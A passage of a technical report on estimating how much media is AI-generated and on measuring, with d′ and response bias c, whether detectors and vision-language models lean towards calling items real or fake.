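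With only two scores, the method gives the same answer as Rogan–Gladen but takes more steps. It becomes useful when the scores vary more, because it then gives strong evidence more weight than weak evidence. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood it maximises is concave, so the method cannot get stuck at a peak that isn't the highest.

All of this assumes that the scores are true probabilities, but those from modern neural networks often aren't. Suppose the detector makes the same errors as before but is overconfident, giving 99% to clips it flags and 1% to the rest. If 2% of clips are synthetic, it flags 6.7% of them, and the procedure settles at 5.8% instead of the 2% it would reach with correct scores. The scores are so extreme that a new prior barely changes them, so the estimate stays close to the share of clips flagged.

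The remedy is to recalibrate the detector first, on labelled items that were not used to train it. For two classes, Alexandari and colleagues recommend Platt scaling, which replaces each logit with a × logit + b and chooses a and b to fit the labels. Temperature scaling, a popular and simpler method, has no b, and they found it often left the scores biased towards some classes. In their tests on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal scans, expectation-maximisation with a bias-correcting calibration beat black-box shift estimation.

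They also advise taking the training prior from the average calibrated score on the held-out items, rather than from the share of those items that are fake. If calibration leaves some bias, the two numbers differ, and using the true share makes the estimate move even when the prevalence has not changed.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* proposes a method that needs less calibration. The method counts the classifier's answers on the items it is most confident about, then works through the rest in order of confidence, updating the prior after each one. It consistently beat expectation-maximisation on handwritten digits and small photographs, but those tests included no synthetic media and kept the appearance of each class fixed. If a new generator's clips score like authentic ones, every method here would count them as authentic, even with better calibration on old fakes.

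### The web-crawl study

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates how much text is AI-generated using 5.1 million web pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. There appears to be no equivalent study for images or video. The researchers evaluated five detectors and used two. Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only pages that contained English.

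To measure false positives, the researchers used the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI-written text, so nearly every flag was a false alarm. They had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the old bilingual ones. They also ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged, so Open Pangram's flags were probably errors.

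A video platform could measure its false-positive rate the same way, on uploads from before 2022. But cameras, filters and compression have changed since then, so the rate on old footage might not hold for new footage.

The true-positive rate is harder to measure, because nobody has labelled which of the newer pages AI wrote. The researchers measured it on benchmark collections of AI text instead. Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of English texts with AI involvement, depending on the collection, and 36% of non-English ones. The researchers left out a collection that overlapped with Open Pangram's training data. Including it would have raised the measured rate for fully AI-generated English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and made the prevalence estimate about a fifth too low.

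Benchmark results were an even worse guide to how Binoculars would perform on the snapshots. It caught 34% to 73% of the AI texts in the benchmarks, but flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram had flagged in recent snapshots.

A statistical model then combines both detectors' flags with these error rates and the uncertainty about them. Its drift terms let each detector's error rates change once after the end of 2021. The researchers had to assume how large that change was likely to be, and they assumed a smaller one for the true-positive rate than for the false-positive rate. The data still led the model to estimate large changes in the true-positive rates. It estimated that Open Pangram's odds of catching an AI-written page fell by about 60% for pages with English and more than doubled for the rest.

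The model estimates that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was 32.8% among English-only pages and 17.0% among pages with no English. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The English figure is more than three times the 10% that Pew found with the same detector a month earlier, partly because the web-crawl study counts only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. The researchers calculate that the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all captured English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above it, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

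The credible interval is much narrower than the real uncertainty, because it takes the model's assumptions for granted. The researchers also tried other assumptions:

| Assumption | Estimated prevalence, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Error rates change once after 2021 (main model) | 23.6% |
| The same, with 14 variations in other details | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| Error rates never change | 27.7% |
| Prevalence never changes | 5.2% |
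| False-positive rate can drift from snapshot to snapshot (pilot on part of the data) | 9% to 22% |

The model fits the data clearly worse if error rates never change, and far worse still if prevalence never changes. With constant prevalence, it can explain the rise in flags only by making Open Pangram worse than chance on pages with English. But in the pilot, a gradually drifting false-positive rate fitted about as well as a single change. The choice between an estimate of roughly 24% and one as low as 9% therefore depends on how steady the researchers believe the detector is.

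### Why a drop in detection looks like a drop in prevalence

The flagged share alone cannot determine the prevalence, because it also depends on the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates. Even with the false-positive rate fixed at 5%, a flagged share of 21.5% could mean a prevalence of 30% and a true-positive rate of 60%, or a prevalence of 19.4% and a true-positive rate of 90%. Running the detector on a million more clips would measure the flagged share more precisely but would not help distinguish between the two explanations.

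A second detector helps in principle. Each clip then has four possible outcomes: both detectors flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of clips with each outcome add up to 100%, so only three are independent. If we already know both false-positive rates from old footage, those three shares are just enough to determine the three remaining unknowns, which are the prevalence and the two true-positive rates.

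That calculation requires the detectors' errors to be independent among items of the same kind. In the web-crawl study, the errors were independent on human-written pages. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the old English pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. The errors were not independent on AI-written benchmark texts, where a text that one detector missed was more likely to be missed by the other. The researchers say this biases their model's prevalence estimate downwards. Image detectors trained on the same generators may well have the same problem.

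The study's estimate varied more for pages without English, which only one detector, Open Pangram, scored. In one set of model variants, it ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%, depending on how much drift in the true-positive rate the researchers allowed. The estimate for English-only pages stayed at about 33% in all of these variants.

Other methods relax the assumption that fakes always look the same. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* treats each class as a mixture of subclasses and assumes that only the subclasses' shares change. For synthetic media, the subclasses could be generators. If a detector catches 90% of clips from an old generator and 30% from a newer one, its true-positive rate falls from 90% to 60% when the fakes go from all coming from the old generator to an even mix of the two. The method needs training data from both generators.

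*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, 2022) considers the harder case in which a new class appears after deployment, and establishes the conditions under which its share can be estimated from unlabelled data. If a new generator's clips get the same scores as authentic footage, no method that uses only the scores can find them.

### Tracking the share over time

An operator can rerun any of these estimators on each week's clips. An online estimator instead updates after every clip. The simplest kind keeps a running average:

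new estimate = (1 − γ) × old estimate + γ × clip value

With the 90% and 5% detector, the clip value is 1.12 for a flagged clip and −0.06 for any other. These are the results of putting a flagged share of 100% or 0% into the Rogan–Gladen formula, and over many clips they average out to the prevalence. The number γ sets how much weight the latest clip gets. A larger γ follows changes faster but leaves more noise:

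| γ | Clips needed to cover 90% of a sudden change | Margin of error at a steady 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | ±7.5 points |
| 0.001 | 2,300 | ±2.4 points |
| 0.0001 | 23,000 | ±0.8 points |

A platform with a million uploads a day receives 23,000 clips in about half an hour, so its estimate can be both current and precise. A newsroom that checks 20 clips a day would need almost four months to collect 2,300, so its estimate will be either noisy or out of date.

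More elaborate online estimators face the same trade-off. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025), which dates the first work on online label-shift estimation to 2021, presents an online form of expectation-maximisation that processes one item at a time. One of its settings acts much like γ. Raising it makes the steps smaller, so the estimate is more accurate but adapts more slowly. In tests on a standard set of small photographs, the online version was usually less accurate than a version that processed all the items together.

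Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, tracks the prior by treating the classifier's most confident answers as true labels. Alsulaimawi proves that, over T items, the method's total loss exceeds that of a decision-maker who always knows the true prior by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of T log T. The average extra loss per item therefore shrinks towards zero.

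The proof assumes that the prior varies smoothly and that the appearance of real and synthetic media does not change. The release of a popular video generator can violate both assumptions at once. If the detector confidently classifies the new fakes as real, this method records them as authentic and lowers its prior, which makes it less likely to flag the next one. Updating faster does not help, because when people switch to a generator that the detector misses, the estimated share of fakes just falls sooner.

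### A hand-verified audit sample

To find out whether prevalence or detection has changed, an operator needs recent clips of known origin. It can get them by regularly drawing a small random sample from all its traffic and having people trace each clip's source.

Suppose the platform in the example audits 500 clips after the new generators appear. About 150 are synthetic, so the audit alone gives a prevalence of 30%, give or take four points. The detector had flagged only about 90 of those 150, so its true-positive rate is about 60%, give or take eight points, and the old figure of 90% is clearly wrong. Even 100 clips would probably have been enough to reveal the drop, because the detector would have caught about 18 of 30 fakes instead of the 27 expected at the old rate.

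The operator can improve the estimate by combining the audit with the flags on all its other clips:

prevalence = flagged share × (share of flagged clips that are fake) + passed share × (share of passed clips that are fake)

The flagged share of 21.5% comes from the full traffic, so it is almost exact. The audit supplies the synthetic share of each group, about 84% of flagged clips and 15% of passed ones. The combined estimate is still 30%, but the margin of error falls from 4.0 to 3.2 points, the same reduction as auditing 300 more clips. The formula also does not use error rates from an older period or a benchmark, so a new generator does not bias it.

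The sample has to include clips that the detector passed. Staff who review only flagged clips learn how many of the flags are wrong, but not how many fakes the detector missed. Clips reported by users are no substitute, since people report what already looks suspicious.

How often to audit depends on how long the operator can tolerate an outdated true-positive rate. A weekly sample of 100 clips estimates prevalence with a margin of error of about nine points, too wide to show small changes. Pooling five weeks of samples reduces the margin to four points, but a sharp fall in detection would probably show up in the first week. An extra sample soon after a major generator is released would be sensible.

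Audits require many more checks when fakes are rare. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample of 500 clips contains about ten fakes, too few to tell a true-positive rate of 60% from one of 90% with any confidence. The operator can audit a larger fraction of the flagged clips and weight the results accordingly, but that does not find the fakes the detector missed. Those would make up less than 1% of the clips it passed, so finding even a few dozen would take thousands of checks.

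The staff who verify the clips also need evidence that the detector doesn't use, such as the original file, the uploader's account of how they made it, or other footage of the same event. If they rely on visible flaws, they will miss the most convincing fakes. Some clips will remain unresolved. If the staff identify 130 of 500 clips as synthetic and cannot settle another 40, the synthetic share of the sample is between 26% and 34%. Auditing more clips would not narrow that range unless the staff could settle a larger share of them.

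## Testing whether a model leans towards "real" or towards "AI"

An operator who knows what share of media is currently synthetic still has to find out what share the model assumes. With a general-purpose model such as a chatbot, testers have to infer this from how the model judges items whose origin the testers know.

### Synthetic items and matched authentic ones

The tester shows the model synthetic and authentic items, one at a time, and asks whether each is real or AI-generated. The tester then uses the true-positive and false-positive rates to calculate d′, which measures how well the model discriminates between the two, and c, which measures its lean towards one answer. Overall accuracy doesn't separate discrimination from lean. About 70% of the clips in *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), a benchmark for video detectors, are fake, so a detector that always answered "fake" would be right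 about 70% of the time. Three of the detectors in that study were perfect or near-perfect on one class simply because they gave almost every clip the same answer.

The authentic items should match the synthetic ones in subject, quality and file format. If only the fakes show explosions, a model that tends to label explosions as fake will look good at spotting fakes. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, warn that real and fake media in test sets often have different compression formats, which gives a model an irrelevant clue. They converted all their videos to one format. The choice of authentic photographs also affects the result, even when they are all ordinary ones. When Yu and colleagues ran a detector called Effort on photographs from eight older benchmarks, it wrongly flagged 14% of the photographs as fake in one benchmark and 98%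 in another.

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested models on closely matched real and AI-generated images. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators recreated it from the description. Four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, then judged whether the images were real or AI-generated. None called a real photograph AI-generated, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes made with Gemini 3 Pro Image.

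The models flagged 5.9% of the fakes and none of the 200 real photographs. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would have flagged both at the same rate, which would be about 12 of the real photographs. So the models could distinguish at least some of the fakes, but they leaned heavily towards "real". Without the real photographs, the 5.9% would have looked like a near-total inability to detect fakes.

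The tester should then repeat the test with different wordings and different labelled examples, in case the lean depends on how the question is put. *Generalizable Detection of AI Generated Images with Large Models* (2026) describes trying 168 combinations of instructions on 2,500 images, half of them real. Some of the instructions were meant to stop the model from favouring one answer.

### Computing d′ and c from counts

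The counts below follow from the percentages in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | AI portraits called "AI" | Real photographs called "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 132 of 132 | 15 of 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 115 of 132 | 1 of 66 |

A rate of exactly 100% breaks the formulas, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. For Fable 5, this gives a true-positive rate of 132.5/133, or 99.6%, and a false-positive rate of 15.5/67, or 23.1%. The function z converts these to 2.673 and −0.734, so

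d′ = 2.673 − (−0.734) = 3.41

c = −½ × (2.673 − 0.734) = −0.97

The same steps give GPT-5.6 Sol a d′ of 3.13 and a c of +0.44. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses these formulas for photographs of animals. It equates a d′ of 3 with 93% accuracy on a balanced test, and a d′ of 1 with 69%. So both models tell the real portraits from the AI ones very well, but they lean in opposite directions.

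Turning c into a prior takes one more step. If the model's scores for real and fake items follow bell curves of equal width, and both kinds of error count equally, the best c for a prior π is

c = ln[(1 − π) ÷ π] ÷ d′

Solving for the prior gives the one that would justify the lean:

implied prior odds = e^(−c × d′)

Fable 5 behaves as if it had a prior of 96% (odds of 27 to 1) that a portrait is AI-generated, while GPT-5.6 Sol behaves as if its prior were 20% (odds of 1 to 4). Both figures are rough, because Fable 5's depends on the 0.5 added to a perfect score and Sol's depends on a single false alarm. A model could also have the same c with a different prior if its training taught it to treat one kind of error as worse than the other.

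### Nineteen models and 1,667 adults on the same portraits

Kim and colleagues gave 19 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, 198 portraits that 1,667 adults had judged in an earlier study. The set has three portraits of each of 66 people: a real photograph, a version by ChatGPT-4o and a version by Google's Imagen 3. Each generator wrote a description of the photograph and then made a portrait from that description. Kim and colleagues tested 14 of the models in June 2026 and five newer ones in July.

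Each model saw four labelled examples, two real and two AI-generated, and then judged the portraits one at a time. The adults also had four practice portraits before judging 20, half of them real. They were right 85% of the time. Their d′ fell from 2.33 for those in their twenties to 0.87 for those in their sixties, but their c was near zero at every age.

The models' c ran from −1.10 to +1.45. The table gives the two extremes and three other models, with an implied prior worked out from each model's rates:

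| Model | AI portraits caught | Real photographs called "AI" | d′ | c | Implied prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.27 | −1.10 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 3.41 | −0.97 | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.8% | 4.5% | 2.42 | +0.42 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 3.13 | +0.44 | 20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 1.11 | +1.45 | 17% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick appear to lean the most, partly because they pick up less evidence about whether an item is real. A model with weak evidence stays close to its prior, so even a moderate prior can produce lopsided answers. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.6 Sol have nearly the same implied prior, although Sol caught almost five times as many fakes.

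A strong lean towards one answer lowers a model's accuracy, even if the model is good at telling real portraits from AI ones. Fable 5 had the highest d′ in the study, well above that of adults in their twenties, but its balanced accuracy was almost the same as theirs (88.6% against 88.5%). Balanced accuracy gives real and AI portraits equal weight. GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly lower d′ than Fable 5 but a milder lean, and it reached 92.8%. At its maximum reasoning setting, Sol labelled no real portraits as AI but still missed 15 of the 132 AI portraits, so the extra reasoning did not remove its lean towards "real".

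Models from one company can lean very differently. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra were close to balanced, while the larger GPT-5.4 leaned strongly towards "real". Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were also close to balanced.

To see how much the results depended on the labelled examples, Kim and colleagues ran the test five more times with different ones. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 26% of the portraits. Part of that is randomness, since repeating an identical prompt changed 1.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 11.6% of GPT-5.4's. But changing the examples changed 6.8% of Sonnet 4.6's answers, well above the 1.5% from repetition alone.

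Fable 5's c of −0.97 comes from the original run, its worst of the six. Its balanced accuracy averaged 91.9% in the other five. If it still caught nearly every AI portrait in those runs, it wrongly flagged about 16% of the real photographs, so it probably leaned towards "AI" less strongly but still did.

The study covers one kind of picture, two generators from July 2025 and one main instruction. The portraits have been online since August 2025 in a form that reveals which are real, so some models may have trained on them. That would probably make those models look better at telling real portraits from AI ones than they are.

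### Crisis video

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RA-Bench, a matched test for dramatic footage. The researchers started with 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and similar events. They gave the first frame of each clip and a written description to nine video generators, which produced their own versions of what happened next. This yielded 16,056 fakes, an average of just under nine per real clip because some companies' safety filters blocked certain requests. The researchers removed the sound from all the clips and re-encoded real and fake ones in the same way.

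Ten general-purpose models saw 16 frames from each clip, without any training for the task. Liang and colleagues asked for the verdict in three ways: on its own, after a 0–100 rating of how AI-generated the clip looked, or after five such ratings for aspects like texture and motion. Each cell below gives the share of generated clips that a model called fake, followed by the share of real ones:

| Model | Verdict only | One rating and verdict | Five ratings and verdict |
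|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% / 28% | 52% / 25% | 52% / 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% / 1% | 3% / 0.4% | 3% / 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85% / 81% | 22% / 20% | 6% / 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% / 74% | 1% / 0.5% | 0.4% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 20% / 11% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average balanced accuracy of 63% when asked only for a verdict. Its scores ranged from 54% on clips by Seedance 2.0 to 75% on clips by LTX. Weak results on video are common. In *GenVideoLens* (2026), most of the seven open models tested were right less than 65% of the time.

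GPT-5.5 gave almost the same results with all three prompts because it had a fixed preference for "real", not because it was reliable. With the verdict-only prompt, its d′ was about 0.70, the same as Gemini's, but its c was 2.06 against Gemini's 0.24. It rated a generated clip higher than a real one 62% of the time, close to Gemini's 64%, but its verdicts barely reflected this difference because they were nearly always "real".

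GPT-5.5 also took the portrait test, where its c was only 0.42, compared with 2.06 on crisis footage. Most of the difference comes from weaker evidence in the clips. When real and fake clips look nearly alike, a judge that starts out favouring "real" has little reason to change its answer. The implied priors are 27% for the portraits and 19% for the clips, so the lean itself is not much stronger on crisis footage.

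The smaller Qwen models behaved differently. Qwen3.5-4B called most clips fake when asked only for a verdict, and nearly all of them real when it first had to rate five aspects. Its d′ was below 0.2 with both prompts, but its c went from about −1.0 to +1.6. A tester who tried only one prompt would have reported a strong lean, in a direction that depended on which prompt they chose.

Twenty people also judged the clips. They labelled 60% of the generated clips and 23% of the real ones as generated, which gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.2. The comparison with the models is rough because people could also answer "uncertain". Still, their slight lean towards "real" suggests that people aren't as even-handed with every kind of media as they are with portraits.

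Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on images or video with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4. The evidence on those models is about text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that all three detect more than 90% of AI-written documents and wrongly flag few human-written ones. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the false positive rate was no more than 1%, so it probably leans slightly towards "human" on text, but that doesn't predict how it would judge a photograph.

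### Tests with only fakes or only real items

Some of the most widely reported tests of chatbots used no authentic items. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes one by NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation. Its analysts made 20 videos of false news stories with OpenAI's generator Sora, removed the visible watermarks with a free tool, and uploaded the videos to three chatbots. They asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Grok failed in 38 of 40 cases (95%), ChatGPT in 37 (92.5%) and Gemini in 31 (78%). NewsGuard counted refusals to answer as failures. It did not name the model versions, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes that they were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

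The failure rates on the 20 fakes matter to anyone who relies on these chatbots, but they cannot show a lean, because they are compatible with very different responses to real videos. If ChatGPT would also have called 7.5% of real news videos AI-generated, its d′ would be zero, meaning it could not tell the two apart. If it would have called only 0.1% of them AI-generated, its d′ would be about 1.7 and its c about 2.3, which is fair discrimination with an extreme lean towards "real".

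With the watermarks left in, Gemini identified every video as AI-generated, while ChatGPT failed in 7.5% of cases and Grok in 30%. So the chatbots could answer "AI" when the evidence was obvious. Some of the errors may have had little to do with how the video looked. For instance, ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources confirmed or were consistent with an invented arrest of a six-year-old. Chomnalez and Marchl pooled the answers to the two questions, so we can't tell from their results whether the wording made a difference.

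An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". Google replied that it had announced verification only for content made with its own AI. In five further tests, Gemini recognised images from Google's generator Nano Banana Pro after NewsGuard removed the watermarks. xAI, which makes Grok, did not respond.

For Full Fact's August 2026 chatbot analysis, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing their own article. They started in February and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Several models called AI-generated pictures real, including one of Earth supposedly taken from the Artemis II spacecraft. The published list has only one case of the opposite error, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market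 fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. It repeated this after Full Fact had published its correction.

That imbalance looks like a lean towards "real", but the analysis doesn't give how many questions were asked or how many answers were correct. Some of the claims involved authentic footage with a false caption, so the sample included real items, but they weren't matched to the fakes. Without the totals, nobody can calculate a false-positive rate.

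OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the consumer version of ChatGPT, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. If the model never opened the pictures, its answers don't show how it judges pictures. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its later retest on the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims. But by then Full Fact's corrections were probably online for Gemini to find. X did not respond.

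Other tests used only real pictures. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes one in which researchers gave seven chatbots ten authentic news photographs. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) ran 15 authentic photographs related to the war with Iran through five AI-detection tools. The tools labelled them AI-generated 13% of the time overall, and one did so 40% of the time. These tests measure false alarms, which can do harm, but a tool that flags 40% of real photographs might be leaning towards "AI" or guessing.

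### Where a lean could come from

A well-designed test measures how far a model leans but doesn't identify the cause. One possibility is an outdated prior from a time when fakes were rare, which would make a model lean towards "real".

A prior left over from a time with fewer fakes can't explain the portrait results on its own, because Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 leaned towards "AI". The 19 models came out over a fairly short period, and most were presumably trained on much the same web data. If that data had set their priors, the models should lean in roughly the same direction. An outdated prior could still partly explain why some models lean towards "real", but so could other causes.

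**No visible flaw.** A model may look for signs of AI generation and answer "real" whenever it finds none. Liang and colleagues found behaviour like this in models trained to detect fake video. They compressed and shrank copies of their clips, lowered the frame rate and added a news-style badge, as might happen to a video shared on social media. Across five model set-ups, the share of fakes caught fell from 46% to 1.4%, while most real clips were still classified as real. The processing had presumably destroyed the flaws the models relied on.

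A judge with a low prior for fakes would also answer "real" when it finds no flaw. Retraining could distinguish the two cases, because more fakes in the training data should raise a low prior but would not necessarily change a habit of answering "real" by default.

**Post-training.** If developers penalised false accusations more than missed fakes during post-training, the model would lean towards "real" whatever its prior. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, seems able to shift a model's lean. Liang and colleagues tested Skyra, a video model built for detection, with and without reinforcement learning. In a set-up that labelled the frames by number, the version with it called 61% of generated clips fake, compared with 54% for the other version, but it also flagged just over 50% of real clips, compared with 45%. The two versions had nearly the same d′.

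The Qwen models reversed their lean when the wording of the prompt changed, although their training data were the same. The instructions in the portrait test may also have had an effect, because they described the task as an "AI-image-detection benchmark", which suggests that fakes are common. Someone who uploads a holiday photograph and asks "is this real?" gives no such hint.

Some researchers try to write a neutral prompt. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026), for example, tells GPT-5.6 Luna that the proportion of fakes is unknown and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Testing whether this works requires comparing it with other wordings. Some changes in wording have little effect. When Kim and colleagues told four models to answer as a typical person in their twenties or sixties, the share of "AI" answers moved by at most 3.3 percentage points. Telling a model the actual share of fakes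 is a more direct intervention.

Asking a model for its reasons is unlikely to show whether it leans towards "real" or "AI". The models in the portrait study often cited overly smooth skin. Answers that mentioned it were 24 percentage points more accurate than average on AI portraits, but 78 points less accurate on real photographs. The models mostly cited smooth skin when they judged a portrait to be AI-generated, whether or not they were right.

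Some evidence suggests that a model can carry a frequency over from its training data to a setting where it no longer holds. In Skyra's training data, the last timestamp was exactly 5.00 seconds for 53% of the generated clips but only 4% of the real ones. On crisis videos, the version without reinforcement learning had a detection rate 49 percentage points higher for fakes that ended at exactly 5.00 seconds than for other fakes. When Liang and colleagues replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the images unchanged, the gap shrank to 1.5 points. Skyra had learned what a timestamp indicates, which is different from learning how common fakes are overall, but the result makes an outdated prior more plausible.

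### Comparing models with different training cutoffs

To separate these explanations, a developer could train several copies of one model on data that end at different dates, keep everything else the same, and test them all on identical items. The explanations predict different results:

| Cause of the lean | Effect of a later cutoff | Most useful extra comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated prior | Implied prior rises | Dramatic and mundane items |
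| "Real" when no flaw is visible | Little change, unless the model learns to see more flaws | Sharp and degraded copies of the same items |
| Post-training | Little change | The same model before and after post-training |
| Wording | Little change | The same model with several prompts |

If the learned prior rose from 2% to 30% between two cutoffs and d′ stayed at 2, c would fall from 1.9 to 0.4. With 1,000 synthetic and 1,000 authentic items, the margin of error on the c of 1.9 would be about 0.25, so the drop would be easy to see.

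But d′ may change. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) compares image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for a model. In the older encoder CLIP, the average AI image was only 0.3 standard deviations from the average real one on the scale the researchers used to tell them apart. In two other encoders, the distances were 2.1 and 2.4, possibly because those two were trained on more AI-generated images. A later training cutoff could therefore raise a model's d′ as well as its prior. Implied priors depend on c × d′, so comparing them accounts for this better than comparing c alone.

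The test should include both dramatic and mundane items, each with matched real and fake versions. A model that has learned that fake storms and explosions are common should have a higher implied prior that an item is fake for those scenes than for pictures of a scratched table. A general habit of answering "real" would affect both kinds. The existing studies don't allow this comparison, because the one on mundane evidence photographs and the one on crisis video used different models and different media.

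All the items should be newer than the latest training cutoff, or some copies may have trained on them. The dramatic ones should also not show identifiable news events, because a model may call unfamiliar news fake, as models did in Zhang and Stadie's experiment.

Outside researchers can run only a weaker version, on models that companies have already released. They would first need to know when each model's training data end, which companies don't always disclose. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates that date by testing what a model knows about recent events. For text, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with different cutoffs on the same people and organisations. Nobody appears to have done the same for judgments about whether an image or video is real.

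Comparing successive releases is a poor substitute, because companies change many things at once. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between accuracy on real photographs and accuracy on AI portraits shrank from 17 percentage points to 11 because the newer model was better at telling real portraits from fake ones. The smaller gap does not show that the newer model expects more fakes, since c hardly moved and the implied prior fell slightly, from 27% to 20%. A few portraits could reverse that fall.

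## Whether models adjust when told the share of fakes

An operator who finds that a deployed model has an outdated prior may be able to correct it without retraining. The prompt can state the current share of synthetic media, give today's date or include labelled examples, and a model with a search tool can look up recent figures. If the prompt states the share, the model only has to combine it with the evidence. If the prompt gives labelled examples, the model also has to infer the share from their mix. The date helps only if the model can also work out when its training data end and how far the share has moved since then. Search helps only if it finds a current figure for the right population.

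### Laubrock's experiment with stated shares

The most direct evidence is about text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each was tested as a base model, trained only to predict text, and again after post-training. The models judged 641 German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries.

Laubrock asked the model whether a human or an AI had written each text, and used the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities it gave to the two answer words as its log-odds that the text was AI-written. In an extra sentence in the prompt, Laubrock told the model that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-written. The texts stayed the same, so any difference in the log-odds between those prompts is due to that sentence alone.

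At a share of 20%, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and at 80% they are 4 to 1, which is 16 times higher. An ideal observer that adopts the stated share as its prior therefore adds ln 16, or 2.77, to its log-odds for every text. The models' average shifts were very different:

| Model | Shift of the base model | Shift of the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 (6% of 2.77) | 10.65 (3.8 times 2.77) |
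| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 (15%) | 6.25 (2.3 times) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 (18%) | 10.93 (3.9 times) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 (36%) | 5.39 (1.9 times) |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 (42%) | 1.21 (44%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 (51%) | 3.67 (1.3 times) |

All the models adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but the base models adjusted too little and five of the six post-trained models adjusted too much. Suppose a model gives a text a 20% chance of being AI-written when the stated share is 20%. If the stated share rose to 80%, an ideal observer would raise that estimate to 80%. A shift as large as the Gemma 3 4B base model's would raise it to 23%, and a shift as large as the post-trained Gemma 3 12B's would raise it to more than 99.99%.

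The base models' shifts were nearly uniform across texts, as they should be. In the post-trained models the shift varied much more from text to text, with a standard deviation of up to 3.14, so an operator could not correct the overshoot by subtracting a constant.

The size of the shift also depended on the wording. The original sentence named the share of AI texts first. Laubrock repeated the test for three of the families with the human share first, which conveys the same information. The shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B and from 5.39 to 4.37 for OLMo 2. For OLMo 3 Think, it rose slightly, from 1.21 to 1.48, but stayed below 2.77.

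A test that recorded only the models' verdicts would have missed much of this. The log-odds of the post-trained Qwen3 shifted by 3.67, but its response bias c moved by only 0.07, presumably because it gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Across all models, text collections and orders of the answer options, c moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and did not move in the other 24. Discrimination (d′) changed little, as it should when only the prior changes. It moved by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

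Most of these models were poor judges even without a stated share. In 13 of the 18 combinations of post-trained model and text collection, d′ was below zero, so AI texts tended to get *lower* log-odds of being AI-written than human texts did. A judge with no useful evidence should always answer "human" when the share of AI texts is 20% and "AI" when it is 80%, so overshooting harms the accuracy of its probabilities more than that of its verdicts.

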